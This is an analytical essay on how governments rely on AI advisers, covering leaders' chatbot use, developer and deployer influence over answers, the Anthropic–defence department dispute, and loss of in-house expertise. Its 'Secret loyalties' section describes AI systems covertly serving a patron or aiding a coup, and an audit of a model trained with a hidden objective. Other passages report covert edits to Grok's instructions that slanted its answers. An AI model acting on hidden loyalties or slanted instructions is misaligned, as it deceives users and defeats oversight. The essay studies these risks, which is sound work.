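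What happened after the session may matter more than the session itself. Venezuelans celebrated in the streets after Maduro's capture, as Grok had predicted, but this was easy to predict because Maduro was deeply unpopular and millions of his citizens had left the country. Officials told *Time*, which Goddard quotes, that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". The success may have made him readier to trust Grok on harder questions, but it gave him little reason to rely on it for something like predicting how a rival's generals would react to an attack.

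In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered to the newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI "quite often" for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the kinds of questions he asked, such as what others had done and whether the government should "think the complete opposite". The answers could affect which options he considers, and asking for the opposite view is a reasonable defence against flattery. His spokesman said the answers served only as a rough guide. Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role* lists Virginia Dignum, a Swedish professor of responsible AI, among the critics. None of these accounts identifies a policy that changed because of a chatbot.

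In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". He said his army regularly used AI to predict its supply needs, and that he had been using it to explore how he and his soldiers make personal decisions, including ones that affect readiness, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. Some coverage described this as a general letting ChatGPT make military decisions. The Eighth Army replied that Taylor used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions, and had only been learning and experimenting, according to Blaze Media's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*.

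Taylor's remarks and the army's reply can both be true, but an army would probably give that reply whether or not it was true. A commander who learns from a chatbot how to weigh a decision may also apply that lesson to many later decisions without consulting the chatbot again.

US Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. He votes on Medicare, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT's answers changed a vote. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to defend her staff after text from Anthropic's Claude turned up in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. The summary was meant for other legislators, and outsiders noticed the chatbot's words only because her staff had left in text they should have removed.

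In March 2025, New Scientist published some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The question about small businesses was close to his department's policy work, but the conversations don't show what he did with the answer.

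### AI systems with a seat in government

Two governments have given AI systems formal positions. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It was to analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and offer technical advice. The announcement is not evidence that ministers follow that advice.

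Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch, Diella was meant to handle public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. If Diella chose the winning bids, it would be doing more than advising, so it is a poor example of advisory AI despite the attention it received.

A system that only takes notes might have more influence than either. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes how Kazakhstan's prime minister, Oljas Bektenov, was shown software that writes the minutes of a cabinet meeting and assigns the follow-up tasks. He asked what that left for people to do. Ministers often leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed, and officials usually act on the version in the minutes.

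### How many officials use it

AI is now widely available inside governments, according to official figures. In December 2025 the US defence department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models, to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By February 2026 the department had counted more than a million users. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that eleven agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced a plan to give up to 6,000 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot.

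In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, though people are not always good at judging how long a task would have taken without it.

Diplomats use AI to summarise documents, translate, prepare briefings and study the people they are about to negotiate with, according to Slunkin, a former diplomat. The British Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to routine emails, such as those about lost passports, for officers to approve or edit.

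Counts like these measure access much better than influence. Someone who used GenAI.mil once to shorten an email counts as one of its million users, just like an intelligence officer who asks it every morning what a rival's troop movements mean.

### Advice that reaches leaders through their staff

A leader who never uses a chatbot may still receive advice from one. Suppose an analyst asks a model to reduce a forty-page report on a rival's army to four pages. A department then reduces the four pages to one, and the president's office reduces that page to a paragraph, both with a model's help. If each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a warning, the warning has about a 51 per cent chance of reaching the president (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and she would not know to ask about it if it were left out.

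Human staff also leave out warnings, so the AI's influence is the difference between what it leaves out and what they would have left out. The AI could do better, since it can read all forty pages when a tired official might skim them. But if all three offices use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of warning, while staff with different interests might have put it back in.

The way much of the American government works already makes this possible. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that whole departments have given leading models to all their staff, while congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. Staff use them to do background research, write memos and summarize bills. The foundation calls these tasks mundane but points out that powerful people base decisions on such documents. The false report about the Chinese ship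 reached commanders this way.

Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for an international meeting in Spain and compared them with those his department had sent him. Slunkin quotes him as finding the two "qualitatively close enough to be scary". This suggests that using ChatGPT's version would have changed little of what he said on that occasion. However, AI and human drafts are probably most alike for routine talking points, and they might differ more when judging whether a neighbouring country is preparing to attack.

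### Gaps in the public record

Most of what the public knows about leaders' use of AI comes from people who chose to talk. Lee wanted to win an argument and Kristersson wanted Sweden to adopt AI, but a leader who depends heavily on a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet. The press also prefers embarrassing cases to ones where an AI summary helped a minister avoid a mistake, so the reported cases are a poor guide to whether AI advice does more harm than good.

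It is unclear whether AI advice shaped the tariffs that Trump announced on most of the world's countries in April 2025. Observers soon worked out that, for many of them, his officials had divided America's trade deficit in goods with the country by the value of American goods imports from it, then halved the result. For Indonesia, a deficit of $17.9 billion and imports of about $28 billion gave 64 per cent, and so a tariff of 32 per cent. When people asked several leading chatbots for a simple way to set tariffs that would balance trade, the answers contained much the same formula. However, an official could have invented it in a few minutes, and no evidence has emerged that anyone in the administration got it from a chatbot.

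Dated records of questions and answers would settle some of this. Governments would need to keep the exact wording, the model version, any standing instructions and the files the model searched. They would also need to keep each draft of a briefing, with the passages a model wrote marked, so that historians could trace a claim from the analyst to the president. These records would show the order of events, but not what the president would have done without the AI's answer. A short note of which way the president was leaning before reading the answer would help with that. For example, a note of Trump's view of the Venezuelan operation on the morning of his session with Grok would be more useful to a historian than the whole transcript.

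Officials who expected early publication might stop asking honest questions, or ask them on their own phones. Governments could reduce that problem by letting an independent inspector read the records in confidence and releasing them decades later. The United States waited decades to release many of the notes that Jost and colleagues used to study presidents' human advisers. Neither measure will work if officials can delete their conversations.

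## What developers can influence when states rely on their models

A model's answers to a president depend in large part on choices the developer made months earlier, and in part on instructions the president never saw. Even a complete record of their conversations would therefore not explain why the model answered as it did.

A company can influence its model's advice openly, by accident or in secret. It does so openly when it publishes a rule, such as that the model will not help anyone make biological weapons, which a government can read before it buys. Accidental influence is a bias the company didn't intend and may not know about, for example one the model picked up in training. Influence is secret when someone at the company shapes the answers for a purpose the customer doesn't know about, such as discouraging ministers from regulating the company. Any of these could produce the same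 slanted answer, so a government that notices a slant still has to find out what caused it.

| What the company controls | What it can change | How a government might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and grading | Which facts and arguments the model favours | By comparing many answers with other models' answers, though this seldom reveals the cause |
| Written rules of behaviour | How the model treats disputed or dangerous subjects | By reading the rules, if the company publishes them, and testing whether the model follows them |
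| A special government version | How often the model refuses, and what it knows | By putting the same questions to the public version |
| Standing instructions | Tone, sources, options and forbidden topics | Easily if the ministry writes them, otherwise mostly by guesswork |
| Refusals | Which questions go unanswered | At once, unless the model gives a weak answer instead |
| Updates | Any of the above | By repeating old test questions after each change |
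| Withdrawal of service | Whether the government gets any advice | At once |

Refusals usually get fixed because users complain about them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its questions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem once it heard about the refusals. If Claude had given the agency vague answers instead, Anthropic might never have learned there was a problem.

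Testing works well for detecting a bias that appears often. By asking each model about 90 questions, a ministry could usually tell apart the models that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most and least often in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios. But if a developer had slanted only the answers about one disputed border, and one in 10,000 of the ministry's possible test questions concerned that border, a random sample of 1,000 questions would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Even then, a single odd answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

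### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions and promised to check future changes more carefully.

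People noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. A less conspicuous change came that February, when Grok's instructions briefly included a line telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered the line because Grok would show them its instructions, which many commercial models are told to keep confidential. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

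Outsiders cannot check either explanation, but if both are true, one person with the right access could change what Grok told all its users about politics without retraining it.

### The America.gov chatbot

Grok also powers America.gov, alongside Google's Gemini. President Trump launched the US government website on 29 September 2026. Its chatbot answers questions from official sources, which often contradicted the president on the site's first day. Associated Press reporters received answers stating that fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming is largely due to greenhouse gases from human activity (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

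Trump's new chatbot began to change its answers while he was still speaking at the launch, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). When asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about his impeachments and criminal convictions. It also stopped answering a question about grocery prices that afternoon, but was answering such questions again by the evening.

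The chatbot's answers were inconsistent the next day. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports getting a refusal at about 9.15 in the morning, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won. By late afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the chatbot continued to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, even while it was refusing some election questions.

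Nobody outside the project has established who changed the chatbot, or whether anyone did. Some headlines blamed the White House, which said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's restrictions, but the agency did not immediately reply. A former government technology official told Lotz that there could be innocent reasons. A question about an election may be so close to the line between official information and political commentary that the answer falls on one side or the other by chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat such questions differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours.

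A deliberate change is plausible because several sensitive subjects became off limits within hours of embarrassing the president. Retraining a large model would have taken much longer, so anyone who intervened that day probably changed the instructions or a filter. The original answers later returned, either because someone reversed the decision or by chance. Publishing dated copies of the instructions, as xAI did for Grok, would largely settle whether the change was deliberate.

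If officials made the change, the deployer rather than the developer was responsible. But a minister who used a similar system for briefings could not tell from a refusal whether Google, xAI or her own colleagues had decided she should not have an answer.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

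In the autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude and to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without human control, and that the people who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mainly about who should set the limits.

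On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's assessment of the risk, emailed Amodei a draft contract and said they were "very close here".

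Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this second case involved a broader law from 2018. The majority read that law as covering any supplier that might manipulate its product so that it stops working, whatever the supplier's motives. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

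According to the California ruling, Anthropic cannot see the questions the department asks Claude Gov, and it cannot alter or shut down a copy already in use. Its two limits exist only in contracts, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. To change the model, Anthropic must supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone relies on it.

The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version. The California judge answered that many other suppliers of military software could do the same and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. The appeals court was more worried about new versions, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

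Both courts had a point. The government had no good evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage, but any customer that wants better advice must eventually accept a new model, along with whatever its developer has put into it. The department's tests would probably catch a new refusal or a general decline in quality, but they would be much less likely to catch a slant that appears only in a few rare situations.

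In the negotiations, the department could harm Anthropic more than Anthropic could harm it. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By June the department was also testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

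But the department could not replace Claude quickly. It gave itself about six months to remove Anthropic's products and insisted that the company keep supplying them in the meantime. That period ended in early September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the transfer of classified work was still under way. The lawsuits may account for some of the delay. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that other agencies were eager to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

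Anthropic kept its limits but lost the military work. To escape those limits, the department had to give up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". A company that depended on military contracts might well have given in. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the label. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

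### Rules on ideological neutrality

The Anthropic dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, but governments also use their buying power to influence models' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards. The models' answers must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

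The order lets a company show its openness by disclosing its standing instructions, its rules of behaviour or its test results, without handing over the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the company has broken these terms, the company may have to pay for removing the model. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 added that agencies should obtain at least the company's acceptable use policy, a description of the model, user instructions and a way to report bad answers.

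These disclosures would help any government. An agency that had seen Grok's instructions in February 2025 could have spotted the line about Musk and Trump immediately. The requirement of neutrality is harder to apply fairly, because officials who answer to the president decide whether a model has met it. The order's examples of bias are all answers that conservatives had criticised. To keep its federal contracts, a developer might train its model to avoid conclusions that the administration dislikes, and the model could then give the president less of the disagreement she needs. Companies often sell versions of the same model around the world, so foreign governments could receive the altered advice too.

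The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. Its protections may therefore be weakest for advice about war.

Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies also publish many of the best models that anyone can download, and some of these avoid questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or give slanted answers. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one of them, DeepSeek's R1, to answer such questions. The retraining removed a known bias, but a buyer cannot correct one it has not found.

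### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers an extreme form of concealed intent, an AI system with a secret loyalty. Such a system would appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. The main danger the report describes is that these systems could help their patron seize power, perhaps by controlling military robots. An AI adviser might help its patron in smaller ways, for example by recommending the patron's allies for important posts, as court favourites did.

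A chief executive would struggle to build the loyalty into a model today because too many employees would have to help or look away. The report argues that this protection may disappear if AI systems take over the company's research. The executive could then order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to include rules against helping with coups in their models' instructions and in their government contracts. They also want independent auditors to check the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering. They say governments should buy important systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control them all.

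The report, published in April 2025, says these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. Researchers have deliberately built models that hide a goal, but there is no public evidence that any model a government uses has a secret loyalty. Such a loyalty would have to survive further training and go undetected through years of ordinary use, and one employee with a copy of the training data could expose it.

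It is also uncertain how well audits would work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its internal numbers or training data. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but a ministry that rents a commercial model has much the same limited access as the team that failed. Auditors with fuller access must themselves be trustworthy, because a government that can examine and alter a model could make it loyal to that government's leader.

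### Models that states run themselves

A government can avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published for anyone to copy. The developer then can't change the model without notice, read the government's questions or cut off the service. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released one such model, Apertus, along with its training data and methods. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to run models from the French company Mistral on computers under French control.

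Even people who have these numbers cannot read a political bias or a hidden instruction directly from them. Apertus is easier to investigate than most models because researchers can search its training text, but that text runs to trillions of words.

The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best commercial ones. This gap matters little for summarising a tax bill but could matter a great deal if a rival's analysts have the better model. A government can get some of the same protection from a commercial supplier, as the defence department did with its fixed copies of Claude Gov. Either way, it needs people who can test and maintain the system.

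A state that runs its own model also controls the model's instructions. A president's staff could tell it to be brief about the opposition's arguments, or to avoid subjects that annoy her. State control of the instructions might protect her from a foreign company but make her more dependent on her own staff.

### Contracts, audits and competition

Contracts protect well against influence that a customer can see. A ministry can require six months' warning before a supplier withdraws, a fixed copy of the model, and a list of every change to the model's instructions. But a contract is hard to enforce when the other party cannot detect a breach. Anthropic could not see whether the military was respecting the company's two limits, and the military could not prove that a new version of Claude was free of hidden bias.

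Audits are most useful against unintended bias, because a developer with nothing to hide can open its training records to auditors and correct what they find. Audits are less reliable against a developer that knows what the auditors will ask. Surprise tests with realistic questions would help, as would protecting employees who report tampering.

Competition among AI developers makes losing a supplier less damaging to a government and lets it compare answers from different models. It can also weaken safeguards, because a government that dislikes one company's limits can look for a company with fewer. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

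For routine work, a good contract and regular testing are probably enough, because officials will see many answers and can correct any bias they find. None of these measures can assure a president that the one answer about the brigades on her border is honest. Her defence ministry could keep two models from unrelated developers, leave both unchanged after testing, and have an analyst ask each the same question. If the models disagreed, she would have a reason to look at the photographs again before mobilising, but even if they agreed, she would still need to ask what evidence both answers were based on.

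## How reliance on outside advice wears down a government's own expertise

An analyst who asks what evidence two models relied on must know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Governments train such analysts mainly by having them do the analysis themselves, and good AI advice makes that training look less necessary.

### An office of 100 analysts

Suppose a foreign ministry employs 100 analysts to assess other countries, then buys an AI adviser that drafts a decent assessment in a minute for almost nothing. Managers can meet their deadlines with fewer people, so they replace only some of the analysts who leave. The few juniors they hire spend their first years editing the model's drafts and get little practice working out for themselves what a troop movement or a bad harvest means. As the experienced analysts retire, fewer people can spot a bad answer. The ministry also gets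 slower at working without the model, which gives it another reason to use the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ministry's own chance of learning the facts keeps falling.

If the office loses 10 per cent of its staff each year and hires 4 people, the number left after *t* years is

40 + 60 × 0.9^*t*.

The headcount falls to about 75 analysts after five years and 61 after ten, and eventually settles near 40. The loss of expertise is greater than the drop in headcount, because only about 35 of the 61 would have learned the job before the AI arrived. If those 35 catch half of the model's bad answers and the 26 newer analysts catch a fifth, the average catch rate falls from 50 to 37 per cent.

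The ministry's assessments might still improve. If the model's error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent over the same decade, the share of all answers that were wrong and got past the analysts would fall from 5 per cent to about 3. The lost expertise would matter most if someone tampered with the model, the supplier withdrew it, or a crisis arose unlike anything in its training. The ministry could double its hiring within a year, but it could not quickly find people with ten years' experience of work that hardly anyone had been doing.

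### Management consultants

Governments were buying outside advice long before language models existed. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that organisations learn by doing, so a government that pays consultants to do its difficult work forgets how to do it. In *Book Review* (2024), which approves of the book, Radanović repeats their question about what happens to an organisation's brain when "someone else is doing the doing". Lord Agnew, a British minister, had similarly written in a letter leaked in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises the civil service" because it keeps the brightest officials away from the most challenging problems.

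In *Consultants and the Crisis of Capitalism*, Mazzucato and Collington accept some outside advice, but say that consultants should give it openly "from the sidelines" and should not be in charge. An AI model that drafts every assessment is hard to judge by this standard, because it has no authority over anyone but does much of the work analysts would have learned from.

The best statistics on consultants come from English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run National Health Service hospitals. Ian Kirkpatrick and his co-authors analysed four years of data and found that trusts which spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. Their 2018 piece in Policy & Politics, *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS*, disputes the British consulting trade body's claim that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they pay in fees.

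Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found, in *The management consultancy effect* (2022), that using consultants was associated with higher demand for them later, which fits the idea that reliance grows. But the team also found that the NHS trusts with the most managers used consultants the most, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*. This counts against the idea that consultants fill the gap left by missing staff. Using more consultants had no significant effect on patients' ratings of their care.

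The causal evidence is weak because nobody assigned consultants to hospitals at random. A trust may hire them because it is already inefficient, and may keep hiring them because its problems continue. The studies also measured spending and efficiency rather than managers' knowledge, so they cannot show that anyone lost skill. *The Big Con* has a similar weakness, since it relies heavily on case histories of projects that went badly. Some of those governments may have hired consultants because years of staff cuts had already left them short of expertise.

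### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1995 the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, one of its own sources of expertise, which had produced about 750 reports since 1972 on subjects such as medicine, energy and weapons. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described the office as widely praised for giving impartial advice to legislators who knew little about the technical issues they had to decide. When it closed that September, the congressman Amo Houghton thanked its staff of more than 200 (Houghton, 1995, *In Memoriam*). The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's spending, and some critics thought the office's reports were as biased as anyone else's.

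The effect of closing the office is hard to isolate. Its supporters often blame the closure for later bad laws, but nobody can say what Congress would have done with its advice, and the House of Representatives also cut its committee staff by about a third that year. Congress still had its research service and its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. In 2019, a review that Congress had requested recommended strengthening those two bodies instead of reviving the office, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*.

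The review's goal was to improve Congress's "absorptive capacity", its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. Congress can find a physicist to testify about reactors, but it also needs staff who can tell when the physicist is wrong or represents a reactor company.

The evidence is better on what outsiders do when legislators lack such staff. American state legislatures range from full-time bodies with large staffs to part-time ones whose members have little help. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes business-friendly laws. Legislators were more likely to use its bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. Joshua Jansa and colleagues found in 2019 that legislatures with fewer resources copied more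 of their bills' wording from other states.

States with small legislative staffs also differ politically from other states, which may explain part of this pattern. Many of these legislatures never had much expertise to lose. The research is therefore better evidence that outside advisers gain influence where expertise is scarce than that their advice erodes it.

### Doctors who lost access to AI

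The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards.

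The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the drop is probably too large to be due to chance. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients, the season or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

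| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. When they no longer had it, they performed about as well as they had at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They had learned nothing lasting from the AI, and it had done them no detectable harm.

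The trial had only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Their results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The two studies also tested slightly different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish centres were using it routinely on other patients. A doctor who has AI for most of the week may pay less attention on the days without it, and such a lapse in concentration might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

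### Juniors who learn with AI

The office's later recruits may never acquire the skill at all. Fan (2026) reviews the experiments on this in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In one, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Access to the ordinary version improved practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In another, professional software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it.

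Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people then work alone. In one of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. The effect also appeared within fifteen minutes, so it may reflect lost momentum more than lost ability.

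*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a test a week later. They took both tests without AI. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The gains faded for the few who had it write the essay for them.

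These results may not conflict, because people can use the same chatbot as a tutor or as a ghostwriter. A junior analyst with a briefing due that afternoon has a strong reason to use it as a ghostwriter, and her manager may not notice that she is learning less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores with AI help overestimated how well they would do without it. A ministry that promotes juniors based on their AI-assisted briefings could end up with senior analysts who cannot do the work without AI.

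Employers outside government appear to be hiring fewer juniors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of the fall. Government offices also tend to hire more steadily than technology firms.

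### Civil servants, intelligence analysts and soldiers

Surveys show that many officials use language models, but no published study appears to have measured whether officials lose skill after they start using them. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. Among British respondents, 55 per cent had used generative AI at work, up from 22 per cent in a 2023 survey. In the EU countries, 65 per cent had used it, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents came from an online research platform, so they may be keener on technology than their colleagues. If the gap between use by staff and adoption by their organisations is real, many ministries cannot know which of their staff still do the analysis themselves.

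British policy could make work without AI rarer. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) quotes a government rule that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI can do better and faster to the same standard. The rule is sensible for any single task, but applied strictly it would remove much of the practice by which junior officials improve. They do most tasks worse than experienced officials at first, and AI may soon do many of those tasks better than either group. Otto and Donaghy support wider use of AI, and 62 per cent of the 2,067 civil service managers and professionals in their survey expected it to improve how their department serves the public.

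Officials have noticed the problem of lost training. In interviews about an Australian government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, staff said that entry-level administrative jobs were important routes into the public service for women (Digital Transformation Agency, *Unintended outcomes*). Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University worries that AI will reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior intelligence analysts develop judgement. Her 2026 article in the CIA's journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues this but does not test it. James Ancell, who worked on foresight in Britain's Cabinet Office, writes that analysts "might not always stand between the data and the decision-maker" (*How AI will reshape government analysis*).

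Part of the concern in the armed forces is dependence on a single supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in March 2026 that he worried about troops relying too much on one tool they could not trust, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). A second supplier would reduce that danger but would not give officers more practice at making the judgements themselves.

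### How AI can add expertise

Many governments have little expertise to lose. A small island state may have two people working on trade policy, and an AI adviser could give them a better first draft than they could write in a week. They might also learn from it.

Weaker staff often report gaining the most from AI. In a survey at the Chinese company Alibaba five months after an experiment with customer service agents, 77.5 per cent of low performers said the AI had made them faster, compared with 67.7 per cent of high performers (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). These figures are self-reported. AI also does not always narrow the gap between workers. In a large online experiment reviewed in *AI and jobs* (2025), ChatGPT did little to reduce differences between groups, and the gap between younger and older workers grew.

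Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. The seniors may have known enough to learn from the drafts. AI could therefore make a ministry's best analysts better while its recruits fall behind. Beginners do not always lose out, however. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports another randomised trial in which law students who had used AI early in a task later did better without it.

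Training officials to use AI may also help. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two cases in Brazil in which a structured method for using AI accompanied gains in productivity. It argues that agencies can get useful results even from free versions of commercial chatbots. The paper's author also proposed the official training course it describes. The results concern productivity with AI, so they do not show what staff could do without it.

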